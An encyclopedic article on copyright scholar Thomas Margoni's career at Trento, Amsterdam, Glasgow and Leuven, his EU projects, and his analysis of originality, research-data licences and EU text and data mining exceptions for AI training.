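# Thomas Margoni: academic career and work on copyright, data and AI

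## Career, collaborators and EU-funded projects

Thomas Margoni is a copyright scholar and Research Professor of Intellectual Property Law at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he sits on the board of the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP). He trained at the University of Trento in Italy and worked in Amsterdam, Stirling and Glasgow before moving to Leuven in October 2020. Much of his work concerns the legal status of data: who may copy text and images to analyse them by computer, and who, if anyone, owns the results. Developers of AI models face both questions. They train their models on very large collections of material, much of it under copyright, and whether they need permission in the EU depends largely on rules about computer analysis that the EU adopted in 2019. Margoni was working on that subject before then.

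Copyright gives authors, or whoever has acquired their rights, control over certain uses of their original works. The most important right here is the reproduction right, the exclusive right to authorise copies, which the EU's InfoSoc Directive of 2001 defines very broadly. According to *EU copyright law in relation to AI training models* (2020), a project page from CREATe, the copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, even a partial copy that a computer keeps only for a moment can infringe. So a biologist who loads ten thousand journal articles into a program to count the gene names in them has made ten thousand copies, although nobody will read them, and needs either the rightholders' consent or an exception that permits the use without it. Copyright is still national law, but the EU harmonises it, mainly through directives, which oblige each member state to write common rules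 into its own statutes. The 2001 directive left most exceptions to each state's choice, so the same research could be lawful in one country and infringing in another. In 2019 the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive) added exceptions that every state must adopt for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations.

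### Trento, Turin and Canada

Margoni took his doctorate at Trento in 2008 with a comparative thesis, *Authorship, ownership and reusability in digital distance education*. Judging by its title, it examined who counts as the author of digital course material, who owns it, and whether other people may reuse it. The Università di Trento's *Curriculum Vitae* of Roberto Caso, a professor of comparative private law, lists Caso and Giovanni Pascuzzi as co-supervisors. Caso co-directs Trento's LawTech research group and has presided over the Italian association for open science. He and Margoni continued to collaborate, and in 2016 they published a chapter on open access with others, including Paolo Guarda and Valentina Moscon, who had also written their doctorates under Caso. LawTech's page *Thomas Margoni* still gives his contact details, now with a Leuven address.

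His education before the doctorate is harder to establish. *Rate My Professor Thomas Margoni*, a profile on the recruitment site Academic Jobs, lists an LLM and a JD besides the PhD and dates studies in comparative law and economics to between 2004 and 2008, but names no university for any of them. JD is a North American title and may here translate an Italian law degree. His institutional biographies leave out his first degree, so where and when he earned it is unclear.

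From 2008 to 2018, Margoni was a non-resident faculty associate of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society in Turin, alongside his posts abroad. He directed its law clinic, SeLiLi, which dealt with free licences. These are standard terms, such as Creative Commons licences, under which a rightholder lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions.

One of those posts was probably in Canada. The Academic Jobs profile mentions a postdoctoral fellowship at Western University in Ontario. His Amsterdam, Glasgow and Leuven biographies do not, but his publications support it. His University of Glasgow staff page, *Dr Thomas Margoni*, lists nine works he wrote with Mark Perry between 2010 and 2013, including one on free software in the Canadian public sector and another comparing how the Canadian and American telecoms regulators treat network discrimination. Perry had joined Western in 1999 and became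 a full professor there in both law and science, according to UNE's *Professor Mark Perry*. A stay at Western around 2010 fits this evidence, but no source gives its dates.

### Amsterdam, Stirling and Glasgow

Margoni was a senior researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). IViR's *Thomas Margoni* describes comparative research on copyright, designs and patents in relation to new technology. It also mentions a Marie Curie grant, an EU award that supports researchers who work abroad. In these years he began to write policy studies regularly, including one with Ben Van Rompuy on the rights of sports organisers in the EU (2014) and one with Christina Angelopoulos and seven others on fundamental rights and the policing of online content through self-regulation (2015).

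After Amsterdam he became a lecturer in law at Stirling, and then a senior lecturer in intellectual property and internet law at Glasgow. The biographies agree on this order but do not date the moves. His work on OpenMinTeD, a text-mining project, helps to date the move to Glasgow. The project ran from 1 June 2015 to 31 May 2018, according to *OpenMinTed*, a page from the Greek Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP). A biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Margoni was a faculty associate, places him at Glasgow while he was still coordinating the project's legal working group, so he had presumably arrived by the end of May 2018. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists partners in Amsterdam, Stirling and Glasgow on the project and marks Stirling's participation as ended. A likely explanation is that the legal work moved to Glasgow with him, though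 CORDIS gives no reason.

At Glasgow, Margoni directed the LLM, a master's degree in law, in Intellectual Property and the Digital Economy. According to CopyrightX's *Thomas Margoni* (2020), he also coordinated CopyrightX:Glasgow, the local affiliate of a Harvard copyright course, and co-directed CREATe with Martin Kretschmer. By March 2020, when that page was last updated, he had also written, usually on commission, for the European Commission and Parliament, the OECD, the EU Intellectual Property Office and the Japanese Patent Office. He has been a visiting professor at Glasgow since he left.

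### The research professorship at Leuven

researchportal.be's *Thomas Margoni*, an entry in a register of Flemish research, dates his membership of CiTiP from 1 October 2020. Two projects begin on the same day. The first is the professorship itself. Its title is about curing EU copyright law of an "innovation-aversion problem", with artificial intelligence as the example, and the register gives its funding line as "ZAP BOF mandates". BOF is the Bijzonder Onderzoeksfonds, or Special Research Fund, from which Flemish universities finance research of their own choosing, and ZAP is the Flemish term for professorial staff. The fund pays for a professor whose main task is research. The other project has the same title without the reference to AI and ran as a BOF grant until 30 September 2022.

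The register does not explain the "innovation-aversion problem", but a working paper from the first year of the mandate gives a fair idea of what it means. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) objected that the CDSM Directive makes the whole field of data-driven AI dependent on an exception. On that reading, a copyright law is averse to innovation when it forbids a new technique that happens to involve copying until legislators create an exception for it. AI is then a natural test case, since machine learning involves a great deal of copying, little of which is done to present works to readers.

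The university funds three more projects under his name from its own budget. They look like doctoral research: one on software patents, one on private-sector data and one on how copyright enforcement affects the freedom to conduct a business. The software patent project began in June 2019, more than a year before he came to Leuven, so he may have taken it over from a colleague.

Margoni probably directs CiTiP's research programme in intellectual property and IT law. JUS's *Thomas Margoni*, an undated biography from a Norwegian provider of legal training, calls him director of "the IP & IT Law programme". This is probably separate from Leuven's Advanced Master of Intellectual Property & ICT Law, which Católica Law's *Jozefien Vanherpe* says Vanherpe, an assistant professor at CiTiP, has directed since the academic year 2023–24. The list of contributors in *AI Act Copyright Interface*, a collected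 volume, describes Kasper Drażewski as a senior researcher at CiTiP and associate director of its "Programme in Intellectual Property & Information Technology Law", which sounds much more like a research programme than a degree. Margoni probably became director after November 2022, because the EOSC Symposium's *Thomas Margoni* (2022), a speaker's biography for a conference on open science held that month, mentions his seat on the board but no directorship. It is unclear who directed the master's before Vanherpe.

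### Collaborators

Margoni has published with dozens of people, but four names recur, and each belongs to a different part of his work.

Mark Perry, the lawyer and computer scientist from Western, is the earliest of Margoni's collaborators. Their joint papers range from computer-generated works and works with several authors to free software, internet traffic inspection and privacy in cloud computing. Perry later moved to the University of New England in Australia, and in 2016 he edited the volume in which Margoni published his chapter on the EU's originality standard.

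Margoni worked on access to research with Lucie Guibault, a colleague at the Amsterdam institute. They wrote *Safe to Be Open*, a 2013 book on the legal protection of research data, with four other authors. They also wrote a 2015 chapter for the OECD on open access to publicly funded research.

Margoni has worked with Martin Kretschmer on text and data mining, and later on the training of AI models. When CREATe released their 2021 working paper, Kretschmer wrote that both men had taken part in the debate on mining exceptions since the Hargreaves Review of 2011. That review of British intellectual property law led the United Kingdom to adopt its own mining exception, and calls for EU action followed. Margoni and Kretschmer's earliest joint publication in the Glasgow list dates from 2021, after Margoni had left for Leuven. Pinar Oruç, then a researcher at CREATe, was the third author of that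 study and of a 2024 article on the lifecycle of machine-learning models.

João Pedro Quintais works at IViR, where he has focused on online platforms and the copyright status of AI output. He and Margoni were among seven authors who in 2020 called for international action on the right to use protected works in AI research. Both signed the 2025 opinion on generative AI from the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars to which Margoni belongs. IViR's publication list *Margoni, T* also includes a 47-page feasibility study from June 2025, written with Quintais and four others, for CommonsDB, a planned registry of public-domain and openly licensed works. The entry does not include a funder, so CommonsDB is not in the table below.

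### EU-funded projects

EU grants have shaped what Margoni worked on at least as much as his university posts. Horizon 2020 was the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, and Horizon Europe is its successor. The Digital Europe Programme funds the use of digital technology. The dates for the largest project, reCreating Europe, come from CORDIS's *Rethinking digital copyright law for a culturally diverse, accessible, creative Europe*.

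| Project | Funder | Dates | Purpose | Margoni's role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMinTeD | Horizon 2020 | 1 June 2015 to 31 May 2018 | Shared infrastructure for mining scientific publications | Coordinated the legal working group | ILSP, CopyrightX |
| reCreating Europe | Horizon 2020 | 1 January 2020 to 31 March 2023 | Research and advice on digital copyright law and access to culture | Led the task on AI and data ownership | CORDIS, EOSC Symposium |
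| Skills4EOSC | Horizon Europe | From 1 September 2022 | Training researchers and data professionals in open science | Participant, duties unspecified | researchportal.be, EOSC Symposium |
| Data Spaces Support Centre | Digital Europe | Under way by November 2022 | Common requirements and good practice for data spaces | Led KU Leuven's part, on legal aspects | EOSC Symposium |
| Mobility data space project | Digital Europe | 16 September 2022 to 15 September 2023 | Groundwork for a common European mobility data space | Participant, duties unspecified | researchportal.be |
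| XReco | Horizon Europe | From 1 September 2022 | A media ecosystem for extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) | Participant, duties unspecified | researchportal.be |

Margoni came to machine learning through OpenMinTeD, a project that linked existing text-mining tools so that scientists in fields such as biology and agriculture could use them on the research literature. A mining system draws on articles, software and annotated word lists from many owners, each with its own licence, so someone has to work out whether the licences allow the combination. *Open Mining Infrastructure for Text and Data (OpenMinTeD)*, by NaCTeM, the text-mining centre in Manchester, lists an examination of licensing law among the project's aims, with recommendations for users and policymakers. In 2016, Margoni and two colleagues presented a method for checking whether licences are compatible, which they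 called "legal interoperability". Two years later he co-wrote a conference paper on training models for natural language processing, one of his first works on the legal position of AI training.

reCreating Europe was a larger undertaking, with an EU contribution of about €3.09 million. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa coordinated ten partners, and three of them were universities from Margoni's own past: Trento, Amsterdam and Glasgow. His task bore the title "AI, machine learning and EU copyright law: ownership issues in training data", as Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruc record in *Interim study on the state of harmonisation of the rights of reproduction*. It rested on three case studies: data scraping (the automated collection of material from websites) for scientific purposes, machine learning on language, and computer vision for moderating images online. CORDIS describes their aim as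 finding out how claims of ownership over information will affect the future of machine learning.

KU Leuven was not a partner in the project, which explains why the interim study gives Margoni's affiliation as Glasgow, although he had already moved to Leuven. The closing booklet, reCreating Europe's *Rethinking digital copyright law for a culturally diverse, accessible, creative Europe* (2023), lists him under both universities. He evidently continued the Glasgow task from Leuven. In March 2023 he presented the project's recommendations on authors and performers at the European Parliament. The rapporteurs of the AI Act and the CDSM Directive, the members who steered the two laws through Parliament, spoke at the same session.

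Since then the emphasis has shifted from copyright in works towards data sharing. In EU policy, a data space is an arrangement by which companies and public bodies in one sector exchange data on agreed terms, and the Data Spaces Support Centre advises the people who set them up. Besides the projects in the table, Margoni has worked on copyright questions in DAFNE+, which tests blockchain-based ways for artists and cultural businesses to earn money, and in ZOOOM, which teaches research partnerships to manage the intellectual property they create together. In 2023 he published an article with his Leuven colleagues Charlotte Ducuing and Luca Schirru on property and governance in the common European data spaces. Property rules give someone a right to exclude others from data, while governance rules determine who may use it and on what terms. In its final recommendations, reCreating Europe had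 asked the EU to check whether these two approaches are compatible.

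## Originality, ownership and open licences

Since about 2010, Margoni has been asking what deserves an exclusive right and who should hold it, in work on scanned paintings, computer-generated content, football matches and research data. The choice between property and governance is a later version of this question. In copyright, the answer depends mostly on originality.

### The EU test of originality

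In EU law a work is original if it is its author's own intellectual creation. The EU first wrote this formula into its Software Directive of 1991, then used it for photographs and databases. For everything else, each country kept its own test. British courts traditionally looked for skill, judgement or labour, while continental courts looked for the author's personality in the work. In his 2014 study *The digitisation of cultural heritage*, Margoni describes the formula as a compromise between the two traditions. When the European Commission reviewed the Software Directive in 2000, it found that twelve member states had lowered their originality threshold for software and three had raised it.

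Between 2009 and 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended the formula to every kind of work under the EU's copyright directives. Margoni relies on five judgments. The Court accepted that an extract of eleven words (*Infopaq*), a graphical user interface (*BSA*) and a portrait photograph (*Painer*) might all qualify. It ruled out football matches in *Premier League v QC Leisure* and, on Margoni's reading, fixture lists in *Football Dataco v Yahoo*. A work is original when its author can make free and creative choices and uses them to put a personal stamp on it, but not when technical rules or a fixed goal dictate the result.

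The Court held in *Football Dataco* that the considerable labour and skill needed to draw up a season's fixtures cannot justify copyright unless the selection or arrangement of the data is itself original. Financial investment cannot justify copyright either, but since 1996 a separate EU database right has protected substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting data, whether or not the database is original. That right does not cover investment in creating the data. Unlike patent law, copyright does not require novelty, so two photographers who independently take nearly the same picture of a bridge can each own a copyright.

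The formula sets a fairly low standard if eleven words can meet it. Margoni expected national courts to keep interpreting it according to their own traditions, and his survey of seven countries contains some evidence of this. A Dutch court found enough originality in a photograph of three shrimps on a plate. The French Supreme Court refused protection to another photograph because it showed only technical know-how and no aesthetic effort. Margoni could not find a requirement of aesthetic effort in EU law.

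### A museum photographs an old painting

Suppose a museum in Munich photographs a seventeenth-century portrait that is out of copyright and puts the image online. Can the museum stop a publisher from printing the photograph?

Copyright in the photograph would require free and creative choices. In *Painer* the Court listed the choices open to a portrait photographer: the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing, angle and atmosphere during the shot, and the developing technique or software afterwards. The museum's photographer makes almost none of these choices, because the aim is an image as close as possible to the canvas. In Margoni's view, adjusting the brightness, contrast or zoom makes no difference, just as it wouldn't on a photocopier. The museum therefore most likely has no copyright in the photograph.

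A photograph of a statue would be a harder case. It turns three dimensions into two and loses something, so the photographer has to decide which side to show and how to light it. These decisions may amount to creative choices, but Margoni insists that a court must look for such choices rather than assume them. He also does not entirely rule out copyright in a photograph of a painting. An English judge had suggested that some skill and care might be enough for such a photograph, but that was under the old British test, and skill alone is no longer enough under the European one.

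A museum's photographs may be protected even if they are not original, because the EU's directive on the duration of copyright lets member states protect "other photographs". Margoni counted seven that did so: Germany, Austria, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Finland and Sweden. France, the Netherlands and, in the prevailing view, the United Kingdom did not. The right lasted between 15 and 50 years, depending on the country, and in Germany it required only a minimum of personal intellectual input. Margoni thought that scans and photocopies would most likely fall short even of that, but he was less sure about pictures taken by a human operator. In December 2018 the German Federal Court of Justice held, in the *Museumsfotos* case, that a museum's photographs of paintings were protected by this right. A publisher would therefore have needed permission to use such a photograph in Germany but not in France.

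Margoni called the right a relic of the time when originality was a matter of national law, and asked the EU to either harmonise or repeal it. He returned to the subject in a 2018 book chapter, "Digitising the public domain". A year later, Article 14 of the CDSM Directive provided that once the copyright in a work of visual art has expired, a reproduction attracts neither copyright nor a related right unless it is its author's own intellectual creation. The publisher can therefore now print the museum's portrait in Munich too. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Who holds copyright in 3D copies of repatriated cultural heritage* (2023) argues that 3D scans of artefacts are unlikely to meet the same threshold.

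This is less than Margoni had asked for. Article 14 covers only visual art, and member states may still protect unoriginal photographs of anything else. It also deals only with copyright and related rights. Italy and Greece have cultural heritage codes that can require a ministry's permission to reproduce listed objects, however old, and Margoni wanted legislators to reconsider those codes as well.

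### Who owns what a computer makes

In *From Music Tracks to Google Maps*, Perry and Margoni (2010) observe that more and more everyday digital content is made with little or no human intervention, yet suppliers still claim copyright in it. Whether those claims are valid depends on the country, since some legislatures have named an owner and others have left the matter uncertain. Perry and Margoni compare the common law, as in Canada, with the British statute, and suggest where such works best fit within copyright. They do not name their preferred owner in the abstract.

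Copyright in a machine-generated work could belong to the programmer, the user, both jointly, the machine, or nobody. The machine is the easiest to rule out because it cannot own property and needs no incentive to create. There are arguments for each of the other options.

The British legislature addressed the ownership of computer-generated works in 1988. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, reproduced in *Part I Copyright* (1991), the author of such a work is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", which could mean the programmer or the user. Authors Alliance's *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025) reports that the courts have ruled on the provision only once, in *Nova v Mazooma*, a case about images that a video game generated during play. The High Court chose the programmer, who had written the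 code and designed the rules for producing the images, over the player, who had merely caused them to appear.

It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. The programmer in *Nova* had decided how the images would be generated, whereas the developer of an image generator does not know what a given user will ask for. Williams, in *Painting by Numbers*, would give the copyright to the user, arguing that AI is a tool like any other and needs no special rule. *Can machines be authors* (2019), on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, argues that the output belongs in the public domain because a learning system changes in ways that neither the programmer nor the user can predict, which breaks the causal link between either of them and the output.

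Goold makes the main objection to a statutory owner in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, arguing that section 9(3) is either unnecessary or unjustified. If a person's creative choices shaped the output, that person is already its author under the ordinary rules. If no one's choices did, the output is not original, and the section removes it from the public domain for no good reason. This argument is hard to answer for anyone who accepts the EU test. Margoni's digitisation study supports a similar conclusion, since he argues there that a fully automated process rules out an author's personal stamp.

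EU law has no counterpart to section 9(3), so AI output must pass the same originality test as any other work. Typing one line and accepting the first picture probably involves too few choices, but someone who works out a composition, selects among many results and edits the chosen one looks more like the photographer in *Painer*, who could be creative before, during and after taking the picture. In March 2025, a US federal appeals court held in *Thaler v Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author. In the United Kingdom, it was still unclear as of May 2025 whether the user or the developer of an image generator makes the "arrangements" under section 9(3).

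### Why a football match is not a work

Sports bodies have long wanted an exclusive right of their own. In January 2013 the European Commission launched a study of the matter. Its primary authors were Ben Van Rompuy, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, and Margoni. *Study on sports organisers' rights in the European Union* (2014) was meant to map who owned which rights in sports events across the 28 member states, analyse how organisers license them to the media, examine licensing beyond the media, above all to betting companies, and advise on whether the EU should act. Van Rompuy and Margoni sent a questionnaire to a legal expert in each country and discussed the results with experts and interested parties at three workshops.

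A sports match fails copyright's originality test because the rules of the game leave no space for creative freedom. Players' choices, even surprising ones, serve to win the game within those rules and do not make the match anyone's intellectual creation. The Court of Justice did say that sporting events have a "unique and, to that extent, original character", using "original" in its everyday sense, and that member states may protect them by other means. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Study on sports organisers' rights in the EU*, no member state protected sports events as such by copyright, though a handful had some special form of protection.

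Van Rompuy and Margoni show that sports organisers hardly need copyright in the match itself. A club that owns its stadium or has exclusive use of it has a "house right" to decide who comes in and on what terms. It can admit a single broadcaster and have that broadcaster sign over the rights in the film and the broadcast, which copyright and related rights protect. Together, the house right and the contract give the organiser effective control over the images of the match. Boek9's *Study on sports organisers' rights in the EU now available* (2014) lists among the main findings that there was no urgent need to harmonise the law in this area.

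Betting was more contentious. France, Poland and Hungary had given organisers a right to consent to bets on their events, and many sports bodies wanted the same throughout the EU. They argued that this right would bring them a fair share of betting revenue and help them fight match-fixing. Van Rompuy and Margoni replied that the money would go mostly to the events that attract the most bets, and they found no evidence that it reached grassroots sport. Legislators could in any case require the organiser's consent through gambling law without creating a general property right in sports events. Van Rompuy and Margoni recommended the Australian state of Victoria as a model, since its rules put the integrity of sport first.

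### Research data and open licences

Scientists often want other people to use their data, but the law may give them exclusive rights over it that they never asked for and may not know they have.

A climate laboratory might post a table of temperature readings on its website, with photographs of the measuring stations, and say nothing about reuse. A researcher in another country wants to merge the table with two others and publish the result. The readings are facts, so copyright does not cover them. Their selection or arrangement might be original, though a list in date order probably is not. Whether the database right applies is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on how much the laboratory invested and whether it spent the money on obtaining and checking the data or on creating them. The photographs may be original, and some countries protect them even if they are not. The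 researcher must also find out who holds these rights, which could be the scientists, their university or a company that paid for the work.

Copyright and the database right arise automatically, without registration or notice, so the laboratory's silence does not count as permission, and a cautious user has to assume the rights exist. A researcher using three tables from three laboratories has to go through this three times, and a careful one may well give up.

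An open licence removes most of the difficulty, because it grants permission in advance for whatever rights exist. The current Creative Commons licences cover the database right as well as copyright. The simplest requires only credit. Margoni released his digitisation study under a stricter one, which also requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms. This condition keeps later versions open, but it can make it impossible to combine datasets whose licences impose different terms. A rightholder can also waive the rights altogether, which suits large collections, where crediting every contributor becomes impractical.

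Margoni first studied which rights exist in research data, then increasingly advised scientists on what to do about them. *Safe to Be Open* (2013) already included recommendations on access and use. He contributed to its chapter on the possible forms of protection, which his digitisation study cites on the difference between copyright in a database and the database right. The OECD chapter with Guibault followed in 2015. According to the University of Glasgow, he and two co-authors at Glasgow produced four short guides for researchers in 2018, including one on who owns research data and one on choosing a licence.

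"Licensing FAIR data for reuse" (2020), which Margoni wrote with Ignasi Labastida, is part of a wider effort in science policy to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). The FAIR principles call for a clear licence on every dataset. The laboratory's table is easy to find and download, but without a licence it is not reusable in this sense.

A licence can also mislead, because it gives permission only where there is a right to license. An institution that puts one on a plain scan of an old painting implies that it owns rights in the scan, which it probably does not. For material without any rights, a public domain notice is more accurate.

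## Text and data mining and the training of AI models

Most text on the web carries no open licence, so a developer who trains an AI model on it needs another legal basis. Since 2018, Margoni has examined what basis EU law provides and whether it should require one.

### Where the copying happens

A start-up might want a program that recognises company names in news articles. The names are facts, which nobody owns, but the program has to copy the articles to find them.

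The start-up first collects and stores several thousand articles. It cleans them by stripping out pictures and tables and converting web pages into plain text, which produces a second set of copies. People or software then annotate the text by labelling each word as part of a company's name or not. A learning algorithm processes the labelled text, usually from temporary copies, and records regularities, such as which words tend to come just before a company's name. These regularities are stored in a permanent file, the trained model, which can then find company names in articles it has never processed.

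At that point the start-up no longer needs the articles. Copyright does not restrict keeping or sharing the model unless it contains a protected part of them. In that case, keeping the model is another reproduction, and putting it online also involves the author's separate right to control communication to the public.

### What a model keeps

Margoni and four co-authors wrote a conference paper that came out of the OpenMinTeD project. *A Legal Perspective on Training Models for Natural Language Processing* (Eckart de Castilho, Dore and colleagues, 2018) examines what a developer could lawfully do with the Stanford NER tool, an existing program for recognising names, under three kinds of licence.

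Text under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit posed no real difficulty. A ShareAlike licence, which extends its terms to adaptations, was harder. They thought a model was not an adaptation of its training text, because an adaptation needs a creative contribution and training is largely automatic, so any equally skilled technician would get much the same result. The ShareAlike condition would then apply only to those protected passages, if any, that survived inside the model. Many shared projects rely on such clauses to prevent misappropriation, as Szkalej and Senftleben point out in a later report on the same problem, so this conclusion is unwelcome to those projects.

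In 2018, the exception most likely to allow mining of unlicensed text was Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, which was written mainly with web browsing in mind. It covers a copy that is temporary, transient or incidental, and an essential part of a technological process. The copy must also serve only to enable a lawful use or a transmission over a network, and have no economic significance of its own. The Court of Justice had applied the exception in the two *Infopaq* cases to a Danish media-monitoring service that scanned newspapers, turned the scans into text, searched for keywords and captured each match with the five words on either side. The exception could cover these steps, but not the final printout, which was permanent.

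Eckart de Castilho and colleagues compared these stages with the steps in training a model. They likened converting the articles to the scanning, examining each word with its neighbours to the keyword search, and the model itself to the printout. But the Stanford model kept at most three consecutive words, whereas Infopaq had printed eleven, and they judged three words too few to be anyone's intellectual creation.

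Margoni developed the point in a 2018 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Machine learning and EU copyright law: Who owns AI?* He answered that whoever can refuse permission for training controls how AI develops and at what price. He reached the same view of the Stanford type of model, but noted that a model that stored enough three-word strings might hold a whole text in shuffled form. He left open whether that would be a reproduction or an adaptation.

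He also worried about how courts would define adaptation, which EU law leaves to the member states except for software and databases. In *Allposters* the Court held that moving the ink of a poster onto canvas makes a new reproduction, even though the paper version disappears and the number of copies stays the same. If courts also judged adaptations by how much of the original survives, the adaptation right would be absorbed into the reproduction right. Margoni wanted courts to weigh the amount taken against the distance between the new work and the old one, a test that a table of word statistics should pass.

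These conclusions fit the models he examined, but large language models can sometimes repeat long passages of their training text. Emanuilov and Margoni took up this "memorisation" in a later preprint. Courts have since split on whether a model is a copy, as Hacker (2026) discusses. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator's model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court found that the model contained song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The German result is compatible with Margoni's approach, since recognisable lyrics are much more than strings of three words.

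### Articles 3 and 4

The CDSM Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as "any automated analytical technique" that generates information from digital text and data. One of them, Article 4, was added to the bill late, on a Dutch proposal.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
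| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| How long copies may be kept | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |
| Can rightholders opt out? | No, and contract terms against mining are unenforceable | Yes, by an express reservation |
| Lawful access required? | Yes | Yes |

The start-up falls under Article 4. It has to check whether each news site has reserved its rights, leave out the sites that have, and delete the articles when it finishes. A university laboratory doing scientific research can use all the sites it has access to, whatever their terms say, and can keep its copies so that the results can be checked. A journalist mining an archive to verify a story has to follow the same rules as the start-up.

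How a rightholder must opt out is not entirely settled. For online material the reservation should be machine-readable, but Stober and Dornis (2025) note in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* that no technical standard exists. Many sites use robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Some lawyers argue that any sentence a person can read now counts as machine-readable. According to Margoni and Kretschmer (2022), in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, some national laws omit the requirement that the reservation be "express", so a bare "all rights reserved" might be enough there.

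Lawful access means that the miner must already be entitled to use the material, for instance through a subscription or because the owner has put it online for everyone. The European Commission wanted publishers to keep selling subscriptions to universities. Margoni and Kretschmer object that a publisher who controls access thereby controls mining, and that documents from whistle-blowers will often fail the condition. Stober and Dornis read the condition much more loosely, so that a researcher could use pirated files that anyone can download. That reading seems wrong, because the condition exists to protect publishers' income and they earn nothing from pirated copies.

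Article 3 is also weaker than it looks. It overrides contracts, but researchers may not break technical locks and have to ask the state for help. Britain has had a complaints procedure of this kind since 2003. Margoni and Kretschmer counted eleven applications, only one of which led to a solution, which was voluntary. Both exceptions also cover reproduction but not communication to the public. A laboratory that trains a model containing protected passages may therefore be unable to publish it. It is also unclear whether the laboratory may show its stored copies to other scientists who want to check the work.

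### Does EU law create property in data?

Margoni and Kretschmer's main objection goes deeper than these details. They do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Copyright protects original expression and leaves facts and data free.
2. A computer cannot analyse a work without copying it, if only for a moment.
3. The EU reproduction right reserves practically every copy, however brief or partial.
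4. The exceptions release only some of the copying that analysis requires.

The owner of a work therefore controls what computers may do with the facts inside it, which amounts to a property right in data. Because the definition of mining covers most machine learning, the EU has, probably unintentionally, regulated AI by allocating rights in the material used to train it.

The least controversial premise is that facts are free for anyone to use. International treaties, the Court of Justice and the recitals of the CDSM Directive all support it. The EU deliberately departs from it in one case, the database right, which creates property in data. However, the premise does not establish whether a given model takes only facts.

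Margoni and Kretschmer are right that text and data mining technically requires copying, but the control this gives rights holders is narrower than the word "property" suggests. A newspaper cannot stop the start-up from finding the same company's name elsewhere, or from paying someone to read the paper and note it down. When the material runs to millions of articles, however, copying is the only practical way to get the facts, so the distinction between controlling copying and owning facts matters much less in practice.

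In *Ensuring Text and Data Mining*, Ducato and Strowel propose a narrower reading of the reproduction right. They draw on *Pelham*, a music sampling case in which the Court held that a sample altered beyond recognition to the ear does not reproduce the recording. If the same were true of text, copies that no human perceives might fall outside the right. But *Pelham* concerned the rights of record producers, and Article 5(1) would have little purpose if fleeting copies were not reproductions. For now, the broader reading describes the law correctly.

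The weakest premise is that the exceptions are narrow. Article 4 allows anyone to mine for any purpose unless the rightholder opts out. Margoni and Kretschmer accept that this reverses the default, and call the change "important, but not sufficient". How narrow the exception is in practice depends on how many rightholders opt out, and Margoni and Kretschmer give no figures for this.

They make a better argument about Article 5(1), which requires that the temporary copy serve a lawful use. Before 2019, one could argue that analysing a text was lawful because no law restricted it. The 2019 directive treats mining as needing an exception, so mining outside Articles 3 and 4 now looks unlawful, and temporary copies made for it lose their protection too. Yet according to a recital, Article 5(1) still applies to mining, so the new exceptions may have narrowed the old one by mistake.

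The argument therefore holds for material that the miner cannot lawfully access, or whose owner has opted out of commercial mining. For everything else, "property" is too strong a word. They would prefer a declaration that extracting facts from a protected work infringes no right. The legislator could have modelled this on Article 14 of the directive, which declares that a plain copy of an old painting attracts no new right.

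Margoni and Kretschmer also predict that small European firms would train on cheaper, older and more biased data, or buy models trained abroad on material that nobody can inspect. They present this as plausible but have no measurements. The comparison with other countries has held up fairly well. Stober and Dornis record that two American district courts have ruled for Anthropic and Meta over the use of books in training. However, the judge in the Anthropic case refused to excuse the company's keeping of pirated books in a library, so the source of the copies can matter in the United States too.

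### Three case studies

In *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç wanted to establish how developers work before judging the law. In 2020 they chose three cases in consultation with scientists and technology companies. They relied on public documents and expert comments, and updated the results in September 2023.

The first concerns research on short-term lets. Scholars who study how Airbnb affects housing need its prices, locations and booking calendars. Airbnb does not open its data interface to the general public, and its terms forbid scraping. Researchers scrape the site anyway, spreading requests over several internet addresses to avoid a block, or get the data from third parties. A study of Corsica used a commercial supplier, AirDNA, and one of New York used Inside Airbnb, a public-interest project that seems to rely on American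 law to collect listings without permission. Research that might persuade a city to restrict Airbnb thus depends on Airbnb's tolerance or on a foreign copyright rule.

In language processing, Margoni and his co-authors found a gap between developers who can train large models and those who must rely on models trained by others. A small project can use out-of-copyright books or Wikipedia, but large language models seem to draw on the whole public internet, and only companies such as Google and OpenAI have the computing power for that. Other developers build on these companies' models, and their own systems then have the same faults. For example, Google's word2vec, which represents words as numbers, picked up gender bias from the news stories in its training data. Outsiders can examine the model but not the stories, so they struggle to trace or correct the bias. It is also hard to remove one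 author's work from a finished model, and the developer may have to retrain the whole model to do so.

The last case is software that helps platforms detect images of subjects such as violence or drugs. Developers can start from open collections such as ImageNet, with over 14 million labelled images, or LAION's set of 400 million captioned images. They resize, crop and rotate the pictures and convert them to greyscale, so one photograph may produce many altered copies, each potentially relevant to copyright. Firms also have reason to seek private data, because open collections are too general for specialised tasks and give no firm an advantage over its rivals. Human moderators judge the doubtful images, and their decisions become further training data.

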